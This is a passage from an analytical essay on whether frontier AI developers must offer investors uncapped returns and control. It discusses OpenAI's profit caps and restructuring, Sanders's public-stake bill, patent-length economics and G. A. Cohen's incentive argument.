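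One tool is structural separation, which would stop cloud companies from also owning the models that run on their computers, much as an American law of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. Another rule would require companies to serve all customers on equal, published terms. Regulators could also set prices directly while allowing a "reasonable return on invested capital", which is close to an official attempt to pay investors what they require and remove the rent. Price regulation limits returns, while separation and equal-service rules limit control over what a company owns and whom it serves, though shareholders would still elect the board.

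Narechania and Sitaraman respond to the objection that regulation discourages innovation by noting that large platforms already discourage some businesses. Economists have described "kill zones", where venture capitalists won't fund startups because a dominant platform would probably crush them. If a cloud company can't favour its own products, more people may invest in applications that compete with them. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that similar rules for internet access helped internet applications grow.

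This is a good argument about applications, but it is less informative about who would pay for the next frontier model. Utilities have long attracted private money at regulated returns, but their customers are fairly predictable. A regulator who looks only at the AI companies that survived may set a return too low to compensate investors for the ones that failed. Separation could also stop Google, Amazon and Microsoft from owning shares in the AI developers they back. They could still build data centres and rent them out, but the developers might have to find other shareholders.

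### Keeping OpenAI's limits

Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, defended the existing limits on OpenAI, which was planning to transfer control of its business from its nonprofit to a public benefit corporation. Goldman (2025) counted more than 30 experts behind the letter, including nine former OpenAI employees. Oliver Hart, who helped develop the theory of control that the case for investors relies on, also signed it, so accepting that theory evidently doesn't commit anyone to giving investors control of OpenAI.

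The signatories wanted to keep limits on both returns and control. Profits above the caps would still go to the nonprofit, which would own any artificial general intelligence (AGI) the company built. The attorneys general could still enforce the duty of the nonprofit's directors to put humanity first. The signatories argued that no price could make up for losing this control, because the nonprofit could never buy the same influence again. They compared the plan to give up control to a nonprofit selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work.

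OpenAI had told a court that it was at a disadvantage because every major competitor could offer investors and staff conventional shares. Some investors had demanded the right to withhold promised money, or to get it back with interest, if the company didn't simplify its capital structure. The signatories replied that the structure was meant to have competitive disadvantages. They added that if OpenAI thought humanity would be better off with it ahead of its rivals, the best reason to think so was the nonprofit control it wanted to remove.

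Not for Private Gain also pointed out that the investors' complaint was about the unfamiliar profit caps. OpenAI hadn't explained why it needed to end nonprofit control as well. This distinction matters because evidence for the return premise can easily be mistaken for evidence for the control premise. OpenAI's revised plan of May 2025 promised to remove the caps and keep the nonprofit in control, but a Not for Private Gain follow-up warned that the mission would no longer take legal priority over profit by default.

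In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defended its restructuring as a response to "intense competition from for-profit companies". The strongest form of this reply is that safeguards at OpenAI do little good if OpenAI falls behind, because a nonprofit that controls a trailing developer can't do much about the leading ones. The signatories suggested that OpenAI could help another American company or the government instead of competing, but that partner might have fewer safeguards than OpenAI. So the strongest objection to the signatories' position is about who would lead in AI, and it applies even if total investment stays the same.

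### Public stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would set a much stricter limit for the whole American AI industry. Fortune (2026) reports that any AI company with annual sales above $200 million would have to give the public half its shares. New companies would have to do the same when they reached that threshold, according to Newsday. A seven-member commission would use the public's shareholder votes to block harmful decisions. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* adds that the government would have equal representation on the companies' boards. Sanders expects the fund holding the public's shares to be worth $7 trillion and to pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend.

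The bill limits both returns and control, and takes much more than rent. An investor who expects 150 from a young company that will cross the threshold would be left with 75. To keep that investor, the company would need an expected payoff of 220. At companies already above the threshold, the transfer couldn't undo past investment, and later investors could pay a price that allowed for the public's half. But they would have seen the government take half of what earlier investors owned, and might fear it would do so again.

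Sanders's main argument is about fairness. In his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he said that AI "was not created out of thin air", and he thinks the public should share the wealth that public resources create. He also wants people to be able to refuse harmful projects. He told NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman "was not enthusiastic" about the idea. Fairness and the power to refuse harmful projects may be good reasons for a public stake, but they don't show that investors would keep funding AI.

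The promised dividends are also in some doubt. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* points out that Norway built its fund from oil revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit. A company that spends more than it earns can pay dividends only by raising more money.

A smaller stake would be much easier to reconcile with private investment. Kalash (2026) suggests in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that governments take non-voting shares or warrants in AI companies that benefit from public computing, contracts or energy support. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at an agreed price, so it takes nothing from investors if the company fails. Either kind of stake would limit returns without limiting control. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the American government 5% of its shares. If every company gave up 5%,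 an expected payoff of 150 would fall to 142.5, and only projects with expected payoffs between 110 and about 116 would lose their investors, though public support might make up for that loss.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also proposes a public fund that would give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth. The proposal doesn't commit the company to anything, but it suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect a modest public claim to deter investors.

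The best reply is that a government that starts with a modest stake may later demand more. The American government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and by June 2026 its $10 billion investment was worth $50 billion, according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*. Private shareholders gained too, so the stake didn't ruin Intel, although nobody knows how the shares would have done without it. The government also paid for its shares, which it wouldn't do under Sanders's plan. But President Trump told Fortune that he "should have asked for more". An AI investor who agreed to a 5% public stake would have to consider whether a later president might ask for a larger one.

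## What a need for incentives would justify, and what it would not

Suppose all four premises are true, and nobody would build frontier AI at the present pace without private investors who expect large profits and a say in the company. That would be a good reason to offer them something, but it wouldn't determine how much, or show that investors and founders are justified in demanding it.

### The smallest incentive that works

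The need for an incentive justifies only the smallest incentive that works. It can justify the return investors require before they will invest, but any return above that needs another justification, such as that the investors have earned it.

Economists have worked this out most fully for patents, which give inventors a temporary monopoly. In *A Word on Optimal Patent Life*, Arditti (1966) objected to giving every invention the same number of years. He thought a patent should provide the return needed to start the research "and no more". But governments rarely know what each inventor needs, so they set one length for many inventions and accept that it will be too long for some and too short for others.

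Nordhaus (1967), in *The Optimal Life of a Patent*, started from the fact that information is expensive to produce and cheap to reproduce. His 1969 book modelled the best length for a patent, and Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate the model in simpler terms. A company pursues an invention if it expects to earn at least the cost of the research while the patent lasts. Extending patents by a year brings some new inventions, but it also lets the owners of all the other inventions charge monopoly prices for another year, and some people who would have bought at a lower price go without.

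For example, suppose every invention is useful for 30 years and is worth 20 a year to society once anyone can copy it. While the patent lasts, the owner earns 10 a year, and the high price costs society 5 a year in lost use. Patents last 10 years, which is enough to bring in 100 inventions. Longer patents would bring in a few more, with research costs of 110, 120 and 130:

| Year added | New inventions | Net benefit from new inventions | Use lost on older inventions | Net effect on society |
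|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 4 | 1,740 | 500 | +1,240 |
| 12th | 2 | 840 | 520 | +320 |
| 13th | 1 | 405 | 530 | −125 |

Each invention made only because patents last an 11th year is worth 600 over its life. Subtracting 55 for use lost under its own patent and 110 for research costs leaves 435. The best patent length is 12 years. An inventor can truthfully say they need a 13th, and their invention would be worth far more than it cost, but society should still refuse because it would have to give the same extra year to 106 inventions that don't need it.

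A profit cap involves a similar choice. Raising it from ten to twelve times the investment might attract a few more projects, but it would also pay more to investors who would have come anyway. Somebody receives that extra profit, whereas nobody benefits from the use lost to a patent, so a cap that is too generous may do less harm than a patent that is too long. Extra control does a different kind of harm. If every investor gets a board majority because a few insist on one, society loses independent boards even at companies whose investors would have accepted them.

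Finding the right amount in practice is very hard. Budish and colleagues conclude that after nearly half a century there is "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on how research investment responds to patent length. Researchers found no increase in research spending after Japan strengthened its patents in 1988, and a study of 60 countries over 150 years found no measurable domestic response either. But companies invent for a world market, so a change in one country may have been too small to matter. From their work on cancer drugs, Budish and colleagues calculate that an extra year of patent protection might raise research investment by 7–24%. That estimate rests on what they admit is a very strong assumption, that shorter clinical trials attract investment only because they leave more of the patent to run.

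Companies' own answers suggest that many inventions don't depend on patents. *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection* (Scherer, 2015) cites a survey of 25 British companies, which expected to cut research by only 8% on average if they had to license all their patents at reasonable royalties. In a survey of 100 American companies, respondents said about 14% of inventions would not have been developed without patents. Secrecy, loyal customers and a head start in cutting costs often protect whoever is first. The survey figures are averages, and drug companies depend on patents much more than most. Still, companies had little reason to understate their need for protection, so the low figures are worth taking seriously.

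*IP and Market Size* (2016) finds that governments should reduce the protection they give inventors as markets grow. An inventor with more customers earns more from each year of protection and so needs fewer years. By the same reasoning, investors who expect an enormous market for AI should need a smaller share of it, though the cost of building frontier models has grown too.

### The kidnapper's argument

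In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), the philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a different objection, about who makes the incentive necessary. In 1988 the British government had cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders said that talented people would produce more at the lower rate, which would make the poorest better off. Without disputing either claim, Cohen asked whether the talented could use them to justify their own high pay.

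He compared their argument with one about a kidnapping: children should be with their parents, and this kidnapper will return the child only if the parents pay, so the parents should pay. A family friend could offer this as sensible advice, but the kidnapper can't offer it as a justification, because the second premise is true only by his own choice.

Cohen doesn't say high earners are as bad as kidnappers. But if they tell a poor person that they will work less if taxed at 60%, the poor person can ask why, since they would still be much better off than the poor if they worked just as hard. The high earners can't reply that the poor need them to be well paid, because their own choice creates that need. They tend to avoid the problem by talking about "the rich" or "the talented" as if describing someone else.

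Some high earners can justify higher pay because the extra work would make their lives miserable, and the pay only makes up for that burden. Others are bluffing and would work just as hard at a 60% tax rate, so the argument for paying them more rests on a false premise and fails. Cohen also sets aside people who say they deserve or are entitled to their pay, since they no longer rely on need alone.

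Cohen was mainly criticizing John Rawls, whose difference principle allows inequalities only if they make the worst-off people as well off as possible. Rawls thought large rewards for entrepreneurs could pass this test if they led entrepreneurs to do things that improved workers' long-term prospects. Cohen accepted the principle but thought Rawls applied it too loosely. On what Cohen calls the lax reading, high pay counts as necessary if talented people would be less productive without it. On the strict reading, it counts as necessary only if the worst off would need it whatever the talented chose to do.

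Suppose a doctor could get £40,000 a year for a hospital job, but £15,000 would cover what she needs to do it and make up for its burdens. Cohen argues that if she really believes in the difference principle, she will take the £15,000 and leave £25,000 for people who are worse off. Rawls describes a just society as one whose members act on its principles in their daily lives. Cohen concludes that such a society wouldn't need to pay its talented members extra.

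### Founders and investors

Cohen set aside the returns on invested capital, but his objection applies to founders because they contribute mainly talent. A founder might say that advanced AI will save millions of lives, yet refuse to build it under an independent board. The more firmly the founder believes this, the harder the refusal is to explain.

The founder might answer that independent directors would misjudge the technology. This is a proper reason, and essentially the one Goshen and Hamdani give, but it depends on the founder having better judgement than the directors, which other people can question. The founder might also say that the company is theirs because they built it. That claim is about ownership, so it would have to justify the founder's control even if they would have built the company without getting control.

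The objection is weaker against investors, because much of the return they require compensates them for risk and for waiting, as high pay can compensate a worker for a miserable job. An investor who puts in 100 and would accept an expected 105 back, but holds out for 110, is bluffing. The harder case is an investor who would be rich either way and refuses 105 only because an equally risky company offers 110.

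Even this investor differs from the doctor, whose £25,000 can go to people who are worse off. If an investor accepts 105 from an ordinary company, the other 5 goes to the remaining shareholders, who may well be richer. That 5 reaches the public only if a tax, a profit cap or a charitable owner directs it there. Cohen's objection is therefore stronger against investors who threaten to leave if the government adopts such a limit than against investors who accept the market return.

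### Replies to Cohen

Legislators may say they have to deal with investors as they are. Cohen largely agrees, since he thinks parents should usually pay the kidnapper, and that it would be "reckless" to abolish incentives that people really insist on. If a low cap would drive investors away, a legislator has to count that loss, however selfish the investors are, so Cohen's objection doesn't establish that the cap is wise. But the legislator can also try to reduce the need for those investors, for instance by finding other sources of money, much as the police look for the child while the parents collect the ransom.

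The philosopher Samuel Scheffler also replied that people may reasonably give their own interests some extra weight. Cohen accepted this, but doubted that a modest allowance for self-interest could justify extremes of wealth and poverty. Such an allowance would more easily justify a teacher wanting an ordinary return on her pension than a founder wanting billions. Scheffler added that some people can't do their best without a particular motive, as when a runner needs competition to reach top speed. Cohen admitted that he hadn't ruled this out. Some founders may be unable to do their best without control, though it would be hard to tell them apart from founders who merely want it.

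Investors can add that no single pension fund sets the market's required return. If one fund accepts 5%, companies will still have to offer everyone else 10%. Cohen replies that a member of a large gang of kidnappers could say the same about leaving the gang. But his comparison relies on kidnapping being plainly wrong, and people can dispute whether investors do anything wrong by declining to finance a data centre at 5%. The fund's trustees are also managing other people's savings, so they can't give up returns as freely as the doctor can give up her salary.

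Those trustees still have some responsibility for what they finance. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that the largest pension funds, asset managers and sovereign wealth funds have trillions of dollars of exposure to frontier AI, and warns that trustees who ignore publicly known risks won't be able to plead ignorance later. *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019) argues that some duties of justice apply only if other people do their part. That could excuse a fund from accepting a lower return when other funds don't, but it gives the fund no reason to oppose a limit that applies to everyone.

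The philosopher Andrew Williams objects that Cohen's demand on private choices can't be publicly checked. He thinks rules of justice must be public enough for people to see whether others are following them, and nobody can see how much of a founder's pay makes up for a real burden, or how much self-interest the founder is allowing themselves. *Gender, Social Justice and Publicity* (2021) argues in reply that a society could restate its egalitarian expectations in ways that pass this test. Williams's objection makes it risky to rely on the consciences of investors and founders. If anything, it favours public limits such as a profit cap, because a cap is a written rule and auditors can check whether a company obeys it.

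### Power over people outside the bargain

Control is harder to justify as a necessary incentive than money is, because control affects people who never agreed to the deal. The founder and investor in the hearing-aid company can divide its profits however they like, but a neighbour's well water isn't theirs to bargain with, so they can't agree to empty the factory's waste into it, even if the investor would otherwise refuse to pay.

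Whoever controls a frontier AI company can likewise put outsiders at risk by releasing a model too early or testing it too little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies that deploy unverified AI agents keep the gains while society bears the wider risk. A founder who wants control would have to tell the people at risk, "I must decide how much danger you face, because otherwise I won't build this." They could reply that they never asked for the AI. The kidnapped child's parents want what the kidnapper offers, but people disagree about whether frontier AI at this pace is worth having.

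Mistakes about control can also be harder to correct than mistakes about profits. If a government lets investors earn too much, it can tax later profits more heavily, but a tax cannot undo a disastrous release.

The smallest incentive that would get frontier AI funded may include very little control. Investors who fear hold-up need protection against losing money, and they can often get it without deciding what is safe, for instance by taking slightly more shares instead of votes. Founders whose vision others can't assess are harder to compensate for giving up control. But they could keep control of research and products while trustees decide whether a model is safe to release, and they would then at least have less power to justify.

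Defenders of private control can fairly answer that somebody has to make the decisions, and that trustees and governments would have power over outsiders too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a private company has a legitimacy problem once its decisions could affect humanity as a whole, but raises a similar concern about a single country making such decisions. It argues that a project run jointly by several democratic governments would probably raise fewer such concerns.

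Ordinary companies endanger outsiders as well. A carmaker's shareholders choose the directors who decide how to build its cars, and pedestrians have no vote. Most people accept this because safety law limits what the directors may do and courts can make the company pay for injuries. Similar laws for AI would make private control much easier to justify, because shareholders and founders would then choose only among options the public had already judged safe enough.

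## OpenAI's profit caps and what they did to its fundraising

From 2019 to 2025 OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn, so its fundraising is the closest thing to a direct test of the return premise. It raised more than $13 billion under these limits. It then announced that investors would no longer accept them, abolished them, and raised far more. How strongly this suggests that profit caps deter investors depends largely on how tight the caps were and where else investors could have put their money.

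### A hundred times the investment

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm that would pay investors and employees "a capped return". It knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise the billions it needed while putting its mission first. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected later investors to get lower caps because they would take less risk.

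The cap was arguably the mildest of the terms. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, which had no obligation to seek profits or pay investors anything, according to ProMarket's *OpenAI abandons move to for profit status after backlash* (2025). Investors agreed in writing that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only directors without a stake could vote on payouts. OpenAI also said that, to avoid a dangerous race, it might merge with another organisation that shared its values, and that investors might then get nothing.

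The first round still raised over $100 million. The investors included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, which may not have cared much about a cap, but also Khosla Ventures, an ordinary venture capital firm. It is unclear how many others refused. GeekWire reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had heard OpenAI was raising $500 million at about this time. If that was the target for the first round, OpenAI fell well short of it, although Microsoft soon invested $1 billion.

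### Twenty times, then six

Scott had never seen a capped-profit company and called the structure "surprising and interesting". In June 2019, he and Microsoft's finance chief asked their board to approve the $1 billion investment, and Scott warned that Google was pulling ahead with its systems for training AI. Microsoft did not invest in the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI also made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling its technology.

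The lawsuit eventually brought out the amounts. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned compilation of the court filings, gives these figures:

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 |

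The three amounts come from an anonymous compilation, which is not an ideal source, but they add up to $92 billion, the total that reporters heard in court. The multiples also fell as OpenAI had predicted. According to *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now".

A cap set at a fixed multiple of the investment becomes less generous the longer an investor has to wait. Getting back six times the investment after five years is a return of 43% a year, but after twenty years it is 9% a year. An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere would do worse over those twenty years with OpenAI, even if it succeeded completely. The 2023 terms solved this problem for Microsoft by raising the cap each year. As long as the cap grew by 20% a year, it would have allowed a return of more than 20% a year on the $10 billion, however late the money came.

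The increase was much less attractive for the nonprofit. Caps rising by 20% a year would still limit investors who made large profits quickly. But if the company's value rose more slowly than the caps, investors might never reach them, and the nonprofit might never receive any of the excess profits it was supposed to get.

### What the $92 billion was

Reporters covering the trial described the $92 billion in different ways. NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* treated it as the value Microsoft's investment had reached. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called it a target, and GeekWire called it a projection from a memo that Microsoft's president sent to the board in January 2023.

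*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) gives the fullest account of the $92 billion figure, which was Microsoft's "target redemption amount". OpenAI had agreed such an amount with every investor, and whatever remained after it had paid them all would go to the nonprofit, so the figure was a cap on Microsoft's return. Microsoft also seems to have used it as a goal, which is natural for an investor that hopes to earn the maximum.

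The $92 billion figure can hardly have been a valuation of Microsoft's stake. In early 2024, a year after the memo, employees sold shares at a price that valued all of OpenAI at $86 billion, according to a Greek report, Insider.gr's *OpenAI*. The $135 billion that reporters also mention is the valuation of the 27% stake Microsoft received in October 2025.

When Musk's lawyer remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella replied that the lawyer should write "92" or "zero" or "negative". Nadella had a point, because a sevenfold return was only the best outcome the cap allowed. Even that overstates what Microsoft stood to gain, since it had also spent heavily on computing beyond the $13 billion.

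Luciano-Adams also reports that David Schizer, a former law school dean who testified for Musk, said the 2023 agreement required OpenAI to pay out $275 billion before the nonprofit received the remainder. That total included Microsoft's $92 billion and $6.08 billion for the nonprofit itself, 100 times the value placed on the intellectual property it had contributed. Ithildin gives the employees' share as $150 billion, which would leave about $27 billion for all the other investors.

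These caps must have seemed remote when the company was worth $86 billion, but by October 2025 it was worth about $500 billion. If someone had bought OpenAI at that price after every cap had risen once by 20%, the holders of capped claims would have received $330 billion in total, and the nonprofit would have kept the remaining $170 billion. The nonprofit's actual share would have been smaller, because this calculation leaves out the claims of people who invested after 2023. But the caps had clearly begun to matter, and anyone who could remove them had a lot to gain.

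### How the caps ended

OpenAI's next big round, in October 2024, raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Insider.gr reports that the investors could take their money back if OpenAI didn't convert into a for-profit company within two years. The round is therefore poor evidence that investors would accept the caps, since OpenAI had promised to convert.

The refund clause shows that investors objected to the old structure strongly enough to write their objection into a contract, which is better evidence than a complaint to a newspaper. But they could have waived the clause at the deadline, and they might have preferred to keep their stakes if OpenAI had been doing well. The clause also gave them a strong position in the next negotiation, which they would have wanted whether or not the caps were intolerable.

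Some investors may not have cared much about the caps. Fortune (2024) suggested that the technology companies reportedly joining the round mainly wanted to stay close to OpenAI and ensure access to its technology.

In December, OpenAI announced that investors needed "conventional equity". Another Fortune article (2024) suggested that some investors might have declined to invest because of the cap and the unusual structure, though it did not name any. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control but kept its plan to end the caps.

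The Information reports that OpenAI believed issuing ordinary shares would satisfy the commitment it had made to SoftBank, Thrive Capital and other investors the previous autumn, even if the nonprofit stayed in charge. If OpenAI was right, those investors' money depended on getting ordinary shares, and they had no contractual right to insist on a different board. Ordinary shares would also allow a stock market listing, which OpenAI's investors generally wanted. A listing lets investors sell, so they could have had good reason to dislike the old profit-sharing units even if the caps had been far too high to affect them.

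Altman gave a different reason for dropping the caps in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that a capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did when there were many great AGI companies. He also told reporters that the change would make OpenAI easier to understand and help it raise money and buy other companies, according to Fortune (2025).

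The letter is more useful than the December announcement for judging the return premise, because it explains why the same cap might be acceptable to investors in one year and not in another. If only one company is likely to build AGI, investors who want a share of it have to accept that company's terms, but once it has serious rivals, they can compare offers. Altman's argument is about OpenAI's position among its competitors, and he didn't claim that nobody would finance AGI if every company had a cap.

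OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation that the foundation still controls, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation received 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27%. Employees and other investors held about 47%, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* confirms that their returns were no longer capped. The foundation now gains in proportion to its shares, whereas before it would have received all returns above the caps.

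Musk's lawyer doubted that the foundation's control meant much, since all but one of its directors also voted on the company's board. The court never decided whether the conversion was proper. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that Musk sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

### Fundraising without caps

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, beating its $110 billion target. The round was more than nine times what Microsoft had invested by 2023. But OpenAI had also grown into a business with 900 million weekly users and monthly revenue of about $2 billion, so it would probably have raised much more than before under any structure.

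The comparison is weaker still because removing the caps can't explain all of the $122 billion. Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026) reports that Amazon promised $50 billion, of which $35 billion depended on future conditions, while Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each. OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's chips, and Nvidia also sells AI chips, so about two-thirds of the round came from two companies that could also profit as suppliers. At most $42 billion came from SoftBank and everyone else. That is still a lot of money, and some of the investors in the round might well have refused a cap.

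The November 2026 round is a reason not to give caps too much credit or blame. OpenAI had wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion but lowered its target to $15–20 billion as investors became more worried about spending on data centres, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Two investors cited in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) put the original valuation target at $1.5 trillion. The first part of the round raised $11 billion from investors including SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. CNBC later put the total at $15 billion, as reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд*.

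OpenAI had no profit caps in November and still raised only about half of what it had first wanted. If it had kept the caps, many people would have blamed them for the shortfall. Market sentiment can change how much a company raises by tens of billions of dollars within months, so it is very hard to see a cap's effect by comparing one round with the next.

### What investors asked for and what they needed

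Existing investors gained most directly from the end of the caps. Microsoft's cap would have been about $104 billion in 2025 if only the $60 billion part had risen by 20%, or $110 billion if all of it had. Its new shares were worth about $135 billion, with no cap on their returns.

Microsoft had made its main investments years earlier, so this gain can't have been necessary to attract them and was therefore economic rent. Microsoft had good reason to ask for it, because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure, and OpenAI got some easier terms in return. But the fact that OpenAI gave up the profit cap in a negotiation doesn't necessarily show that the cap was stopping investment.

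A better argument for paying early investors more than they agreed to is that it may encourage others to back the next risky company, because they would expect to renegotiate any cap if the company succeeded. But that expectation would also make future caps less credible. Investors will readily accept a cap they expect to be removed before it costs them anything, so their investment would not show whether they would have invested under a lasting one.

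### When a cap matters

How much a cap reduces an investor's expected payoff depends mostly on how much of that payoff comes from enormous successes. Economists often describe lopsided outcomes like these with a Pareto distribution. Suppose every successful investment returns at least its original stake, and the chance that it returns more than x times the stake is

x^(−a)

The number a is called the tail index. When a is 2, the chance of getting back more than ten times the stake is 1 in 100. When it is 1.1, the chance is about 1 in 13. A lower tail index therefore makes enormous successes more common. The formulas below apply only when a is greater than 1, because otherwise the average is infinite.

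Without a cap, the average successful investment returns a/(a−1) times the stake. With a cap of c times the stake, it returns

(a − c^(1−a)) / (a − 1)

The difference between the two, as a share of the original average, is c^(1−a)/a, which is the share of the expected payoff that the cap removes. Failed investments don't change this share, because they pay nothing with or without a cap.

| Tail index | Average success without a cap | Successes above 100 times | Removed by cap of 100 | Removed by cap of 20 | Removed by cap of 6 |
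|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 3 times | 1 in 1,000 | 6.7% | 15% | 27% |
| 1.1 | 11 times | 1 in 160 | 57% | 67% | 76% |

The 100x cap could therefore cost an investor almost nothing or more than half of their expected return. Defenders of the return premise can fairly say that the last row is the relevant one for a company trying to build AGI. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

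Whether such a loss drives an investor away still depends on their rent, which is how far their expected return exceeded what they needed. Suppose an investor puts in 100, needs to expect 110 back, and has a one-in-four chance of success, with a payoff on success that has a tail index of 1.1. Without a cap, they expect 275. A cap of 100 times the investment lowers this to 117, so they still invest, but a cap of 20 times lowers it to 90, so they don't.

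A second investor has a 40% chance of success and a tail index of 1.5. They expect 120 without a cap and 112 with a cap of 100, so they also invest. But a cap of 20 reduces their expected payoff by 15% to 102, which is too little, even though the first investor stayed after losing 57%. A defender of the return premise therefore needs to show both that frontier AI has a low tail index and that investors expect little more than they require. These conditions are in some tension, because the enormous wins that a cap would limit also tend to make the investment attractive.

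Nobody knows the right tail index for AI companies, and it can't be estimated from a single company. The distribution also changes as a company grows. Someone who invested in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion would have 100 times their money only if OpenAI were worth $15.7 trillion, nearly thirteen times its valuation in November 2026. This ignores dilution, the fall in an investor's percentage stake when the company issues more shares. If dilution cut that stake by a fifth, OpenAI would have to be worth $19.6 trillion.

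A cap that high was unlikely to limit these investors' returns, but nobody had offered them one. A cap of six times, like Microsoft's from 2023, would have taken effect at a valuation of $942 billion, again ignoring dilution. OpenAI passed that valuation within about two years. The investors of 2024 therefore had a financial reason to object to a cap at the lower multiple, and the popular description of OpenAI as having a 100-fold cap makes their objection look less reasonable than it was.

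The cap would, however, limit the earliest investors. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, a cap of 100 times the original investment would affect anyone who bought in at a valuation below $12.5 billion, ignoring dilution. It would have cost some of them a great deal, but they agreed to it in 2019, when a hundredfold return looked unlikely and their alternative was probably a startup with much weaker prospects.

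### Money that went to rivals

Altman's reason for dropping the caps raises the possibility that investors who refused OpenAI's terms simply bought shares in another AI company, in which case their money stayed in AI. Suppose OpenAI and one rival would each raise 50 without a cap. OpenAI then adopts one, and loses 20 to its rival and 5 to property companies. What happens if the government later caps both depends on the people who switched:

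| | OpenAI | Rival | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Cap at OpenAI only | 25 | 70 | 95 |
| Caps at both, and switchers prefer capped AI shares to leaving AI | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Caps at both, and switchers prefer to leave AI | 25 | 25 | 50 |

OpenAI loses half its funding when it alone has a cap. Under a universal cap, the AI industry could lose between a tenth and half of its funding. OpenAI's experience is therefore closer to a worst case for a universal cap than to an estimate of its effect. The table assumes the two companies have similar investors and are subject to the same law.

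Investors had alternatives to OpenAI. China Daily (2024) reports that at the end of 2024, when OpenAI was asking for conventional equity, Anthropic had just received another $4 billion from Amazon and Musk's xAI had raised around $6 billion. Both companies were public benefit corporations, the form OpenAI wanted to adopt.

These deals don't show that investors chose OpenAI's rivals because of its caps. Microsoft still had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, so Amazon had an obvious reason to back a different company. Some of xAI's investors may have been backing Musk himself. OpenAI was still apparently worried about its rivals. According to Ithildin, Altman stated in a court declaration that certain investors with access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made more than passive investments in competitors.

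The largest investors can also back several AI companies at once. Amazon owned part of Anthropic and still promised OpenAI $50 billion in 2026. A cap at one company may therefore change how these investors divide their money without making them choose only one.

### Income the caps did not touch

Microsoft accepted caps on almost everything it invested before 2025, but this is weaker evidence against the return premise than it would otherwise be, because Microsoft could also profit from OpenAI in ways other than its shares. In recorded testimony at the trial, the Microsoft executive Michael Wetter said the company had collected nearly $9.5 billion in revenue linked to OpenAI by March 2025 (Republic World, *'Amateur City'*; Quartz, 2026). In the year to June 2026 alone, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books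 $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*).

This was revenue, and Microsoft has not disclosed how much of it was profit. Microsoft has to pay for the chips and electricity that OpenAI uses, and some of the revenue may have been money it had invested in OpenAI. But if Microsoft kept even 20 cents of each dollar, it earned nearly $5 billion in one year, and the caps did not limit those earnings.

OpenAI had also agreed to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030. Exame's *OpenAI renegocia acordo com Microsoft e deve economizar US$ 97 bilhões* (2026) says these payments could have reached $135 billion if OpenAI grew fast enough, more than the $92 billion cap on what Microsoft could earn from its shares. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* reports that the companies have since limited the payments to $38 billion. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's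 cloud services.

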